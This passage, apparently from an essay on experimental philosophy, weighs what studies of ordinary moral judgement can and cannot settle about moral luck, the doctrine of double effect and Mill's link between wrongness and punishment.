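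Most experiments on helping compare a selfish motive with a wish to benefit others. *How Donor Motives Shape Third-Party Perceptions* (2026) points out that people may also give from different good motives, such as compassion or a wish to correct an injustice. Kant and Hume disagree about good motives, so the usual comparison does little to settle their dispute.

### Arguments that depend on what people think

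Even if everyone blamed Anna more than Beth, Anna might not deserve more blame. People in Los Angeles and on Yasawa disagree about how much intention matters, and we cannot settle which of them is right by counting how many people hold each view. Mill proposed a standard for correcting ordinary judgements, so he could accept every result here and still say that some of these judgements are mistaken. An experiment can support his case indirectly if it shows that a judgement comes from a source nobody would defend, such as an exaggerated estimate of risk.

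Some philosophical arguments have premises about ordinary judgement. The puzzle of moral luck, for example, arises only if people feel that the unlucky agent is more to blame while also believing that luck shouldn't count. Kneer and Machery conclude that there is no such puzzle about outcomes, since very few people who compare the two cases feel that the unlucky agent is more to blame. This seriously challenges philosophers who claimed that nearly everyone feels this way. It does not address Nagel's other kinds of luck, including luck in temperament, and punishment remains a problem for anyone who thinks it should follow blame. Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, argues that even one person's intuitions are never entirely consistent, so every philosophical account has to reject some of them. On that view, an unpopular verdict counts against a theory but does not refute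 it.

Thomson's explanation of double effect is also partly psychological. She thinks people confuse judging an act with judging the person who does it. Cushman's participants rated acts as less permissible when the agent wanted harm. We would expect this result whether they were confused, as Thomson would say, or right, as Anscombe would say, so the ratings don't support one view over the other.

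Mill himself tied calling an act wrong to thinking it deserves punishment. Cushman's results count somewhat against this, because outcomes affected people's judgments of punishment far more than their judgments of wrongness. But Mill counted a guilty conscience as punishment, while Cushman asked about punishment in general or time in prison. Someone who would not send the runner to prison for the poppy seeds could still think he ought to be ashamed of himself.
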